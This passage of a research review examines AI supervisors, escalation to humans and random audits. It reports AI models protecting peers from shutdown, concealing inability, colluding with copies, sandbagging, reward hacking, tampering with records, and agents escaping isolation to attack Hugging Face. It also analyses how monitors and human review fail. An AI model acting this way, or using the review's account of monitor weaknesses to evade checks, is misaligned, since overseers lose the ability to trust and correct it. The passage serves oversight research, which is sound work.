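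*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication with 50 runs per condition, found effects in the same direction as the original study in most scenarios, though rates for one of its five models differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. It also replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would be fired for a low score. Across four models, protection of the human did not differ significantly from protection of the AI. This suggests a general reluctance to cause harm, or a habit of acting like a loyal colleague, more than solidarity among AIs. Dawn Song, who led the original research, told Kahn that her team doesn't know the cause.

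The premise that a supervisor knows its limits is harder to support. Judges are often overconfident, and a judge that believes its wrong verdict isn't hiding anything. But a supervisor could know that it is generally bad at long proofs without knowing which ones it has misjudged. Some reasoning models also have internal signals that a question has no answer but answer it anyway, as an earlier section described. Strategic non-abstention requires at least this much self-knowledge, so it can't explain every confident error.

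It is also unclear why a supervisor would benefit from hiding that it can't judge a case. Its verdict would be partly a guess, which may harm its goals as easily as serve them, and refusing openly may work just as well. Kahn reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 refused openly, telling users that it would be unethical to complete a task that led to another model's shutdown. However, concealment could still help a supervisor that wants an output to pass whether or not it is good, because escalating would let a human reject it. A supervisor might also expect developers to replace it if it escalates too often. In the mislabelling experiments, most Claude judges declined when given the option, but Sonnet 4.6 still gave the wrong label in 26.7% of calls.

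Finally, a supervisor that expects random audits has a reason to be honest. But an audit can show that a verdict was wrong without showing whether the supervisor knew, so concealment can be mistaken for ordinary overconfidence. Warnings may not help much either. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), telling agents that people would monitor them only slightly reduced collusion in market decisions. That result also counts against the fourth premise, because agents that were calculating their chances of being caught should have responded more to the warning.

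The first premise therefore has the strongest support and the third has the weakest. All four might hold for a supervisor in some situations, but nobody has shown them holding together in a case the supervisor couldn't judge.

### When every agent leaves the checking to others

A supervisor can also miss a problem because it never looks. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than an average of $1,000 per patient. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 patients at $4,000 each. Even if it discharged the other 73 at $500 each, the average cost would be $1,445. No program could meet both goals, so the models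 had to choose between safety and cost.

Some runs used a single agent, and others used a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's programs was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

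Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, so they found fewer of its failures. When they did find one, they were more likely to ignore it or treat it as someone else's job. Averaged over the models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams did. Accounting for testing, discovery and attempted fixes reduced the difference to 4 points.

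That analysis can't fully establish the cause. An AI model identified these behaviours from the transcripts with access to each run's outcome, which might have influenced its labels. Diffusion of responsibility also explained less in a second task, building a news recommender, where it consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7. All the agents were Claude models.

The result still matters for escalation because, on the sepsis task, requiring programmers to report safety concerns to the manager did not reliably close the gap, and neither did having agents review each other's work. An agent that never tests the whole program has nothing to report. The most reliable solution combined a written safety specification with one agent responsible for the whole program's safety and able to change any part of it.

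### Colluding without communicating

Two models can collude without exchanging messages or making an agreement. They need to favour the same outcome, and the judge needs to recognise which outputs serve it. The supervised model can then produce such an output and the judge can pass it. Two copies of one model are especially likely to meet these conditions, because whatever leads one copy to produce an output may lead the other to approve it. In *Model Organisms of Collusion*, Rivera, Spiesberger and colleagues (2026) trained two models to behave this way and found that correcting one known kind of collusion removed most, but not all, of the other kinds.

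Shared mistakes can produce the same verdicts as a common goal. A developer could distinguish the two by showing the judge the same output in a setting where the verdict has no consequences. If the judge flags the problem there but passes the output in use, it was able to detect the problem. If it passes the output in both settings, a shared blind spot is more likely.

Using a supervisor from a different developer, with different training and values, might help. The mislabelling results give some support for this, since judges from other companies mostly gave the right label to transcripts about values that Claude models defend. Differences between models can also make supervision more useful. Goel, Strüber and colleagues found that stronger models trained on weaker models' labels improved more when the two models were less alike.

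But models from different companies may be less diverse than they seem. The same paper found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. The peer-preservation experiments covered models from six developers, and all of them showed some protective behaviour, so changing the supplier might not remove that tendency. A very different supervisor may also be too weak to follow the work. Diversity is most useful when the second supervisor is about as capable as the first and tests show that it flags cases the first one passes.

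### Can tests reveal deliberate underperformance?

A model that sandbags hides an ability by deliberately underperforming on a test. This differs from strategic non-abstention, in which a supervisor hides that it lacks an ability. Tests for sandbagging are still useful here, because a supervisor that approves a bad output may have been able to catch the problem.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team prepare five models, two of them trained to underperform on certain tests. A second team had 160 person-hours to find those two by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and probing activations. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one underperformer and wrongly flagging all three normal models. After another 80 person-hours, when it could also train the models, it classified two correctly.

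Training worked much better for restoring performance than for identifying which models were underperforming. A single correct example of the task restored both underperforming models to full accuracy, but it sometimes also improved models that hadn't been trained to underperform. This suggests a way to check a supervisor. If training on one worked example makes it accurate on long proofs, it probably had much of the ability already. If many examples don't help, it may lack the ability. However, Taylor and colleagues trained their models to underperform, and a model that underperformed for its own reasons might be harder to correct.

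A simpler test compares a judge's accuracy with chance. A judge that guesses between "pass" and "fail" should be right about half the time. If it is right on only 30 of 100 cases, the probability of doing that badly by guessing is about 1 in 25,000, so it is probably working out the right answers and avoiding them. However, *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small models told to underperform favoured answers in a particular position instead of avoiding the right one. The test also can't detect a judge that hides its ignorance, because that judge would be right about 50% of the time, the same as an honest guesser.

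### Getting a supervisor to admit its limits

If training rewards guessing, developers can use the scoring rule described earlier, which penalises wrong verdicts but not abstentions. With a penalty of 4.5 per wrong verdict, the best policy is to answer only above 82% confidence. But *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that training may produce a model that abstains on nearly everything. This can happen when answering every question would lose points on average and the same parts of the model control abstention across questions. As the model answers less often, it gets less feedback from answering, and the KL penalty that should pull it back towards its original behaviour also weakens. Within ten training steps of one experiment, a small model stopped answering questions it could still solve.

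GRPO, the training method described earlier, can also cancel the chosen penalty. Suppose a model abstains seven times in a group of eight and answers once, with a reward of r. The group average is r/8 and the standard deviation is |r|√7/8, so the answer's advantage is

(r − r/8) / (|r|√7/8) = ±√7 ≈ ±2.65.

The advantage is +2.65 for a right answer and −2.65 for a wrong one, whether the penalty is 1 or 100. In groups like this, the model learns to answer when its confidence is above 50%, instead of above 82%.

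*KARL* (2026) also found that a fixed reward of this kind can make abstention the dominant response, while rewarding only right answers eliminated abstention. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), however, a moderate reward for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Che and colleagues recommend making the model always answer and using a calibration reward like the one described earlier. This avoids the collapse, but a supervisor that behaved differently after training could evade this method.

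Another approach is to separate the honest report from the verdict. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts an honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can switch on after the main model has answered. Because the adapter is off while the main model works, training it to be very cautious can't make the main model worse at its job. A developer could ask such a reporter whether a judge had been able to follow a proof.

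Simply asking the judge is less reliable. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked ordinary models 11 yes-or-no questions about whether they had sandbagged. Llama-3.3-70B falsely confessed on 3 of them and Llama-3.1-8B on 6, while three other models made no false confessions. A reporter therefore needs testing on judges known to be competent as well as on those that aren't.

Developers could also escalate any case where a probe predicts an error but the judge states high confidence. This could catch both concealment and a trained habit of guessing. But the probe may learn to detect something else. In Taylor and colleagues' game, a harmless habit of using double negatives could set off a deception probe. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) warns that a probe for collusion may detect the instruction to collude, and tests this by including agents that received the same instruction but refused. Similarly,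 a probe for hidden ignorance should be tested on hard cases that the judge gets right, since it may only be detecting difficult topics.

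## What happens to a case once a human receives it?

People often approve escalated cases without examining them closely. Most of the requests they receive are harmless, so approving a request is nearly always right, and the rare dangerous one is easy to miss. Sending people fewer requests, with better evidence for each, should help, but some cases are too hard for either the human or the AI supervisor to judge.

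### How cases reach people

Apollo Research's *Watcher* is a monitor that checks what a coding agent wants to do before the agent does it. An action goes through up to four stages:

1. About 60 built-in rules recognise common safe and dangerous commands. A rule can allow a command, deny it, pass it to the next stage or send it straight to the engineer.
2. A small, fast model scores the risk of whatever the rules didn't settle and approves the safest actions.
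3. A slower evaluator scores the rest, using more of the conversation and the engineer's recent decisions.
4. If the score reaches a threshold (6 by default for shell commands and file edits), the engineer sees the score with an explanation and can approve, deny or revise the action.

A company can also set a higher threshold at which Watcher denies the action without asking anyone. In a sample configuration, Watcher sends shell commands to the engineer if they score at least 4 but below 8, and denies them at 8 or above. These scores measure risk rather than confidence, so a 5 could reflect either the evaluator's confidence that an action is mildly risky or its uncertainty about whether the action is safe.

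OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can act without permission inside a restricted area called a sandbox. It used to need the user's approval to do anything outside the sandbox, but a second model can now decide instead. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The agent took 9,280 of them in the sandbox, and the second model reviewed the other 720, approving 713 and denying 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

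This differs from escalating when unsure. As with Claude Code's classifier, an action that the reviewing model doubts but approves never reaches the user.

Companies also check agents' work afterwards. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes the usual arrangement, in which monitors flag suspicious transcripts and human reviewers decide whether the activity is concerning. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its own coding transcripts over five months. None triggered the highest level of alert, and about 1,000 triggered moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests. The moderate alerts went to people at a rate of about seven a day, few enough for a team to read closely.

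### Volume and false alarms

If a monitor checks a million actions a day and escalates 1% of them, humans receive 10,000 cases. At five minutes each, these take 833 hours, or a full day's work for 104 people. The table compares this with the rates in OpenAI's snapshot, scaled to a million actions.

| What reaches a person | Cases per day | Hours at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Every action outside the sandbox | 72,000 | 6,000 |
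| 1% of actions | 10,000 | 833 |
| Only denials that leave the agent stuck | 300 | 25 |

People usually answer a permission request in far less than five minutes, which is how anyone copes with the first row.

Very few of these cases are real problems. Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* gives a catch rate of 93% for high-severity failures, with false alarms on under 1% of harmless actions. Suppose 100 of the million actions are dangerous, the false-alarm rate is the full 1%, and every flagged action goes to a person. Then

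- true alarms = 0.93 × 100 = 93
- false alarms = 0.01 × 999,900 ≈ 9,999.

One case in 109 is dangerous, and reviewers spend about nine hours reviewing cases for every dangerous one they receive. A reviewer who approved every case without reading it would be right 99% of the time. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise the share of dangerous cases to about one in 12, whereas catching all 100 dangerous actions instead of 93 would barely change it.

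The reviewers must then recognise the 93 dangerous cases. If they did no better than the paid testers in Anthropic's study, who refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, they would stop 13 and allow the other 80.

Computer security teams already work under similar conditions. Srikumar and Nguyen report that analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and that 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout.

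### Do people examine what they approve?

Anthropic found that its testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands they saw early in a session, but only about 5% of those they saw after 50 or more requests. Researchers call this decline approval fatigue. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those with long sessions may have been less careful from the start.

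In the same data, the classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught 6 of those 116, so they would have added little as a second check.

People did better in an experiment where bad actions were common. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) had participants supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had authorised. Participants who had to approve each action refused about 60% of those seven. The rarity of bad actions may explain part of the gap between this result and Anthropic's, but the tasks and the people also differed.

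Even developers who review code carefully often approve some of their agents' actions without looking closely, according to *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a survey of 203 developers by Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026). Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action this way, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was not statistically significant. Developers who had heard of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve actions without looking closely than those who hadn't (70% against 43%), even after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much the developers used agents. These are self-reports from a sample that doesn't represent all developers.

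Part of the problem is that requests can leave out what the user needs to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request gave too little information to judge it. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

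Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when the suggestion is wrong, and it can affect even people who aren't tired. Accountability seems to reduce it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less of this bias.

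### The argument that agents weaken their overseers

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the way companies design and deploy agents makes people worse at overseeing them. It starts from what Bainbridge (1983) called an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less its operator practises the task or follows what is going on, yet the operator has to take over in the rare and difficult cases.

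Reviewers' mistakes can also create a feedback loop in any model trained on human approval. A tired reviewer may approve a plan because it reads smoothly. If developers count that approval as success, training favours confident summaries that are easy to skim, and these make the next reviewer less careful. The model can then exploit the reviewer's errors to earn reward, much as models could exploit a judge's confident errors in the training experiments described earlier.

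The evidence for this argument is uneven. The studies above strongly support the claim about inattention. On skill, Bodkin and colleagues describe randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which developers learned a new programming library with or without AI. Those who used AI ended up worse at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging, and weren't significantly faster on average. But the developers were learning something new, so the result doesn't show that experts lose skills they already have. Mitchell and colleagues call the feedback loop a potential one and offer no experiment in which a model learned to exploit tired reviewers.

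One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to approve one step of a plan already under way. Neither side has several years of measurements.

Their remedies include breaks, rotating staff between tasks, regular practice without AI, and making sure that reviewers don't benefit from approving. They also suggest canaries, which are known errors planted among the real cases to test whether reviewers catch them. Anthropic's swapped command was in effect a canary. In the example above, adding 500 canaries a day would raise the share of bad cases from 0.9% to 5.6% and add about 42 hours of review. A company would learn how often its reviewers miss a bad case, and reviewers would have more reason to look. But canaries are also a form of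 workplace surveillance, and reviewers might learn to spot them instead of real errors.

### The case for fewer, better-chosen requests

Trębacz and colleagues conclude instead from approval fatigue that asking too often is itself a security risk. Frustrated users turn off the restrictions or write standing permissions so broad that they allow almost anything. A sizeable minority of the OpenAI users they looked at had allowed every command beginning with "python". Anthropic similarly found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests.

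People also seem to take some requests more seriously than others. Anthropic's users reject only 3% of requests to run a command but 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. This shows that the same users will say no when they understand the question. It doesn't prove that they catch more dangers in plans, because a plan is easier to have an opinion about and a user may reject one for reasons unrelated to safety.

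Reducing the number of requests can also go wrong. In a simulation in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), fewer requests helped only if the remaining ones were the ones that mattered. In the initial sample of the experiment with the simulated day, the system blocked 25 percentage points less overreach when participants wrote rules in advance about which actions needed approval than when it asked about every action. An automated reviewer may choose better than users, but it makes mistakes too. OpenAI's reviewer denied 90.3% of actions in a synthetic test of overeager behaviour, and the user would never have heard about the rest. Anthropic concedes that its classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action.

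Mitchell and colleagues also want to reserve people's attention for decisions that need it, but the two camps disagree about what happens to someone who gets three requests a week instead of three hundred. That person has more time for each request but may know much less about what the agent has been doing. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger, and canaries would be one way to do it.

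### When the human can't judge the case either

Experts don't agree on a verdict for some cases, including many of the responses that people labelled in the JEV training experiments. A system that sends such a case to one reviewer gets a clear answer that a second reviewer might have reversed. Asking several reviewers and recording how they split shows the disagreement, though it multiplies the work. If the split persists, someone with authority has to set a policy, because further review won't settle the matter.

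In other cases, nobody has the knowledge or the time to follow the work. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm reviewers long before the output becomes too difficult for experts. Cadena 3's *¿La solución para agentes de IA rebeldes?* gives the example of an incident at the AI company Hugging Face that involved almost 12,000 agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, said there was too much data to understand what had happened without relying on AI.

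Bodkin and colleagues propose that an independent examiner pick a piece of AI research and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help, as in a thesis defence. If they couldn't, work that depends on it would stop until they could. The same test would suit reviewers of escalated cases, since someone who can't explain what a change does has no basis for approving it. Reviewers also need a way to abstain. Watcher's engineer can approve, deny or revise, but has no option for "I can't tell". If a system records a guess as a human verdict, it conceals that nobody has judged the case.

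A persuasive explanation can make this harder to notice. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took fluent writing or the presence of citations as signs of accuracy. AI supervisors may be vulnerable too. Anthropic found that its classifier did worse at catching overeager actions when it could read the agent's messages and the results of its commands. A human reviewer who starts with the agent's account of why an action is safe may have the same trouble, but leaving out the account can remove context the reviewer needs.

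### Using AI to help the reviewer

In assisted review, an AI model helps the human reviewer reach a verdict. The simplest form is critique, where the model lists possible faults and the reviewer checks each one. Instead of asking "is this long proof correct?", the reviewer can ask smaller questions such as "does line 40 follow from line 39?". In debate, two models argue for opposite verdicts and the reviewer decides between them. The hope is that a false claim will be easier to expose than to defend, because the opponent can point to the exact step that fails.

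Critique is already used every day. OpenAI has an AI reviewer check every code change proposed inside the company, and tunes it to make only a few comments, each likely to be useful, because people would stop reading a long list of doubtful ones. There is less evidence for the more ambitious methods. Bodkin and colleagues say that progress on overseeing systems that outperform people has been limited to restricted settings, and they know of no documented case of a leading AI company using such an oversight protocol in production.

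The danger is that the reviewer simply adopts the assistant's verdict. The case then goes back to being decided by an AI model, with a human signature on it. Suppose the assistant recommends a yes-or-no verdict and is right with probability a. Let r be the chance that the reviewer overrules it when it is right, and c the chance that the reviewer overrules it when it is wrong. The final verdict is right with probability

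a(1 − r) + (1 − a)c.

With a = 0.80, r = 0.05 and c = 0.50, the pair is right 86% of the time. If fatigue lowers c to 0.10, the pair is right 78% of the time, which is worse than the assistant alone. The human improves on the assistant only when

c / r > a / (1 − a).

A reviewer improves on an 80% accurate assistant only if they are more than 4 times as likely to overrule it when it is wrong as when it is right. For a 95% accurate assistant, the ratio has to be above 19. So as assistants improve, reviewers have to be much more discerning to improve on them. People in Bowman and colleagues' 2022 experiment improved on their assistant, but that assistant was far weaker than today's models.

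The assistant may also share the supervisor's blind spots, as second judges often did in the experiments described earlier. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers record their own view before seeing the AI's recommendation. This protects their independence, but it takes longer, and it doesn't help when the reviewer has no view to record. In that situation, the assistant is most useful if it points to evidence the reviewer can check, such as a failing test or a sentence in the source document.

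### What an escalation should contain

Most approval requests in current products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Take the case from the first section in which a user asked an agent to "cancel my job" and the agent chose a job by its name. The usual request would show a delete command with a job number. A better one would have four parts (the details here are invented):

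| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | Is job 4471 the one you want to cancel? |
| Evidence | Two running jobs have similar names. Job 4471 belongs to a colleague, and deleting it would permanently destroy nine hours of work. |
| Source of the doubt | You didn't name a job, so the agent chose the closest match. |
| Default | Both jobs keep running until you answer. |

The supervisor should ask a question that the recipient can answer. Only the user knows the answer to "is this the job you meant?", whereas "is this command safe?" leaves the user to do the supervisor's work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study based on 18 interviews and a survey of 115 practitioners, recommends separating what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. It also recommends letting users reject a whole approach as well as a single action. Otherwise, an agent that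 isn't allowed to delete a job might try another command with the same effect.

The evidence should describe consequences, including whether anyone can undo them. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line displays of changes) were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets without close review. This is only a correlation, and careful people may be more inclined to read diffs, but a diff does give the reviewer something specific to check.

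The supervisor can show the reviewer where to look by stating the source of its doubt, without revealing its verdict. For example, it can write "The agent chose this job by name" and leave out "probably unsafe, 70%", which could sway the reviewer toward agreeing.

For most agent actions, the safe default is to hold the action while the agent works on something else. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation says that after a denial, Codex may continue only by a materially safer route and must otherwise stop and ask. If Claude Code is running with nobody to ask, repeated blocks end the process. But waiting can also do harm. Stopping halfway through a database migration could leave the data unusable, and a threatening message can do damage while it stays online awaiting review. Developers therefore have to choose a default for each kind of case and make sure that an unanswered request isn't recorded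 as an approval.

An approval should also be narrow. When a Codex user overrides a denial, the approval covers one retry of that exact action, and the reviewing model can still deny it. Watcher's evaluator, by contrast, receives the engineer's recent decisions when it scores later actions. That could help it learn what the engineer wants, but Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A tired engineer's approvals could make the evaluator more lenient.

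## When could humans stop checking a supervisor's confident verdicts?

Humans could stop checking most of a supervisor's confident verdicts on one kind of case once random audits have found almost no errors there. But that evidence applies only to one supervisor judging one model, and either may change within weeks. Checking very few verdicts is much easier to justify than checking none, at least while people can still recognise a wrong verdict.

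In a handoff, developers treat an AI supervisor's verdicts as ground truth in place of human labels. They then train and test other models on those verdicts, so an undetected error can spread. *Types of handoff to AIs* distinguishes trusting AIs from putting them in charge of decisions. For example, a developer could accept a model's verdicts on which replies break a content policy but let people decide what the policy is.

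There seems to be no accepted standard for how much evidence is needed before humans stop checking. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, found very little guidance on how much human oversight to keep alongside an AI judge. Banks have mature rules for validating their models, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that US regulators left generative AI out of the 2026 revision of those rules.

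### Why escalated cases are not enough

Suppose two supervisors each judge 100,000 outputs and escalate 5,000. The first is wrong on 95 of its 95,000 confident verdicts (0.1%), and the second on 4,750 (5%). If both escalate the same cases, human reviewers who see only those cases can't tell the two supervisors apart.

Trends in escalation don't help either. If a supervisor escalates half as many cases as last month, it may have become more accurate or more overconfident.

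### What a random audit can show

Suppose a supervisor's confident verdicts have a true error rate of r. The chance of auditing n of them at random and finding no errors is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of r at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

A bound of 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 audits without an error. Finding even one or two errors raises the bound:

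| Audits | No errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% | 0.21% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 0.016% | 0.021% |

At five minutes each, 3,000 audits take 250 hours. The number of audits needed is the same whether the supervisor gives a hundred thousand verdicts or a hundred million, so auditing stays practical as volume grows. But a 0.1% bound on the error rate still allows 1,000 errors a day if the supervisor gives a million verdicts a day.

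To pass reliably, a supervisor needs an error rate well below the bound. A supervisor with a true error rate of 0.05% has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 audits without an error, and even at 0.01% the chance is 74%.

The bound is also an average across all kinds of case. If the 3,000 audits cover ten kinds equally, each kind gets 300 audits and a bound of 1%. Related cases also provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, simulated eight equally good systems on tasks from 40 software repositories. An analysis that treated tasks from the same repository as independent falsely found a difference between systems in 18.8% of runs, compared with 3.5% for an analysis that grouped tasks by repository.

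Checking the results repeatedly and stopping when they look good causes another error. In a second simulation, Ameur and colleagues recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after each of 3,000 cases. The interval contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of runs. A method designed for continuous checking raised this to 99.5%, though its intervals were wider.

A developer can use the supervisor's confidence to decide which verdicts people check, provided that every verdict has a known, nonzero chance of selection. For instance, people could check a random 20% of verdicts with confidence between 0.90 and 0.95, and 1% of those above 0.95. Each error found in the first group then counts as 5, and each error found in the second as 100. This weighting keeps the estimated number of errors correct on average, even if confidence predicts errors poorly. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood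 Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested a method of this kind with several AI judges that all failed on the same 8% or so of cases. Its intervals remained valid because their validity depends on the random selection, not on the judges' accuracy. If verdicts above 0.99 could never be selected, however, the estimate would leave out their errors.

Other methods rely more heavily on confidence. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) presents methods for limiting the share of unsafe responses that escape human review to a target level. The methods came close to the target on one set of labelled responses, but two of them slightly exceeded it on another set, which included prompts disguised to defeat automated judges.

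*Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) describes a random audit in which researchers checked 272 of their AI judges' verdicts by hand and confirmed 261. The other 11 all came from one benchmark with 245 audited verdicts, and none confused "supported" with "unsupported". By the 3/n rule, the upper bound on the rate of this serious error is about 1.2% for that benchmark. That is good evidence for a research benchmark but far too weak for approving dangerous commands.

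### When the auditor is wrong too

The 3/n rule assumes that auditors recognise every wrong verdict. If they recognise only a share s of them, the bound becomes 3/(n·s). With s at 80%, 3,000 clean audits give a bound of 0.125% instead of 0.1%. If auditors recognised only 13.6% of wrong verdicts, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused, the bound would be 0.74%, and reaching 0.1% would take about 22,000 audits.

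Auditors can also mark right verdicts as wrong. Suppose they do this 1% of the time, they recognise 80% of real errors, and the supervisor's true error rate is 0.1%. In 3,000 audits, they will report about 32 errors, of which about 30 are their own mistakes. A standard correction, which Ameur and colleagues trace to Rogan and Gladen (1978), recovers the true rate:

true error rate = (reported rate − f) / (s − f),

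where f is the auditors' false-alarm rate. Here it gives (1.08% − 1%) / (80% − 1%) ≈ 0.1%. But if f is really 0.9%, the same audit implies an error rate of 0.23%, so the developer has to know the auditors' false-alarm rate extremely precisely. It is more practical to have other experts re-examine the 32 reported errors, although this can't recover errors that the first auditor missed.

An AI auditor needs the same correction. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) notes that people still have to label cases to measure an AI judge's error rates, and any uncertainty in those rates carries over into the final estimate. A developer with few human labels may do better to use them to audit the supervisor directly.

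### Why the bound expires

An unchanged supervisor can become less accurate when the model it supervises changes. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of AI judges that assessed whether web agents had completed their tasks. One judge, GPT-4o, recognised 88% of successes in the shortest third of runs but only 36% in the longest third. Length may not be the cause, but an agent with longer runs could still look much worse than it is.

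Correcting for the judge's old error rates doesn't solve this. Suppose a judge recognises 88% of successes and 90% of failures from an old agent, but only 36% of a new agent's successes. If the new agent succeeds on 60% of tasks, the judge passes 0.6 × 0.36 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 25.6% of its runs. Using the old rates, the corrected success rate is

(0.256 − 0.10) / (0.88 − 0.10) = 20%,

which is a third of the true figure. In Ameur and colleagues' partly simulated test with four agents, reusing fixed error rates led to estimates that were wrong by up to 24.5 percentage points. It never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 runs. Random audits of each agent kept the average error below 0.3 points.

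The problem is worst during training, when the supervised model keeps changing. As in the experiments with JEV, a single audit at the end can't show whether confident errors have become more common. A new version of the supervisor also needs a new bound, since newer judges are not always better calibrated.

Re-validation repeats the audits after each change, so 50 updates at 3,000 audits each would require 150,000 audits. If only the supervisor has changed, a developer can test the new version on cases that people have already labelled, which takes almost no human time. But those cases contain the old model's outputs, so they can't reveal new kinds of mistake by the supervised model, and they may have leaked into the new supervisor's training data. Re-validation also misses anything that goes wrong between two checks.

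### Other ways to find confident errors

Random audits are an inefficient way to find rare, dangerous flaws. If one output in 10,000 has such a flaw, 3,000 random audits have a 74% chance of including none. A developer can instead plant outputs with known flaws among the supervisor's cases. If the supervisor catches 300 out of 300, its miss rate for flaws of that kind is at most about 1%, with 95% confidence.

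Planted cases are hard to make realistic. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published the *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), which contains 10,919 records of AI agents at work, for testing AI monitors. It has 103 natural examples of reward hacking, in which an agent gets around a task's rules to score well, but its sandbagging examples come mainly from models that METR told to underperform. METR warns that these prompted examples are often obvious, and considers success on the dataset neither necessary nor sufficient for a monitor to detect real risks.

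*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports a test of AI auditors on models with planted behaviours. One auditor distinguished models with a specified behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. Another, which wasn't told what to look for, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. The first auditor failed mostly on a few subtle or rare behaviours, which would also be the hardest for people to plant convincingly.

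Developers can use held-out domains to test whether a supervisor works on subjects they left out of its training and calibration. The number of domains matters more than the number of cases. If a supervisor does well in all of ten randomly chosen domains, the 95% upper bound on the share of domains where it fails is still 26%. Developers can hold out only domains that people can label, so the test provides little evidence about work that nobody can judge.

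Delayed outcomes, such as a bug that appears months after a supervisor approved the code, can reveal errors that reviewers would have missed too. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and colleagues to examine defects and record how much human and automated review each had received. But this evidence arrives after the harm, and perhaps after the company has replaced the supervisor. Some errors also have no visible outcome. If a supervisor blocks a harmless action, nobody sees what the action would have done.

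A supervisor that recognises a planted case might judge it more carefully than a real one. Random audits of real work avoid this problem if people choose which verdicts to check after the supervisor has given them. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* similarly used 8,600 real transcripts so that the agents under study would have no staged test to recognise. But real transcripts don't come with correct answers.

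Audits also need trustworthy records. Market Business News' *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* describes an economic model by Gans and Holden in which infrequent random audits can deter every type of agent they consider. This works only if evidence survives attempts to hide it, the agent can't learn in advance what people will audit, and penalties are strong enough. More frequent audits deter some violations but give the remaining violators more reason to hide theirs. The result is theoretical, but AI agents have already tampered with their own records.

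### AI reviewers in the Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with agents that it meant to keep isolated from each other. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 attacked Hugging Face in the incident mentioned in the previous section. The news report cited there gave a figure ten times as high. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, so they had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. This used about $400,000 in computing credits and produced over a thousand pages of analysis.

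The investigators checked this work in several ways:

- They read many messages and selected parts of transcripts themselves.
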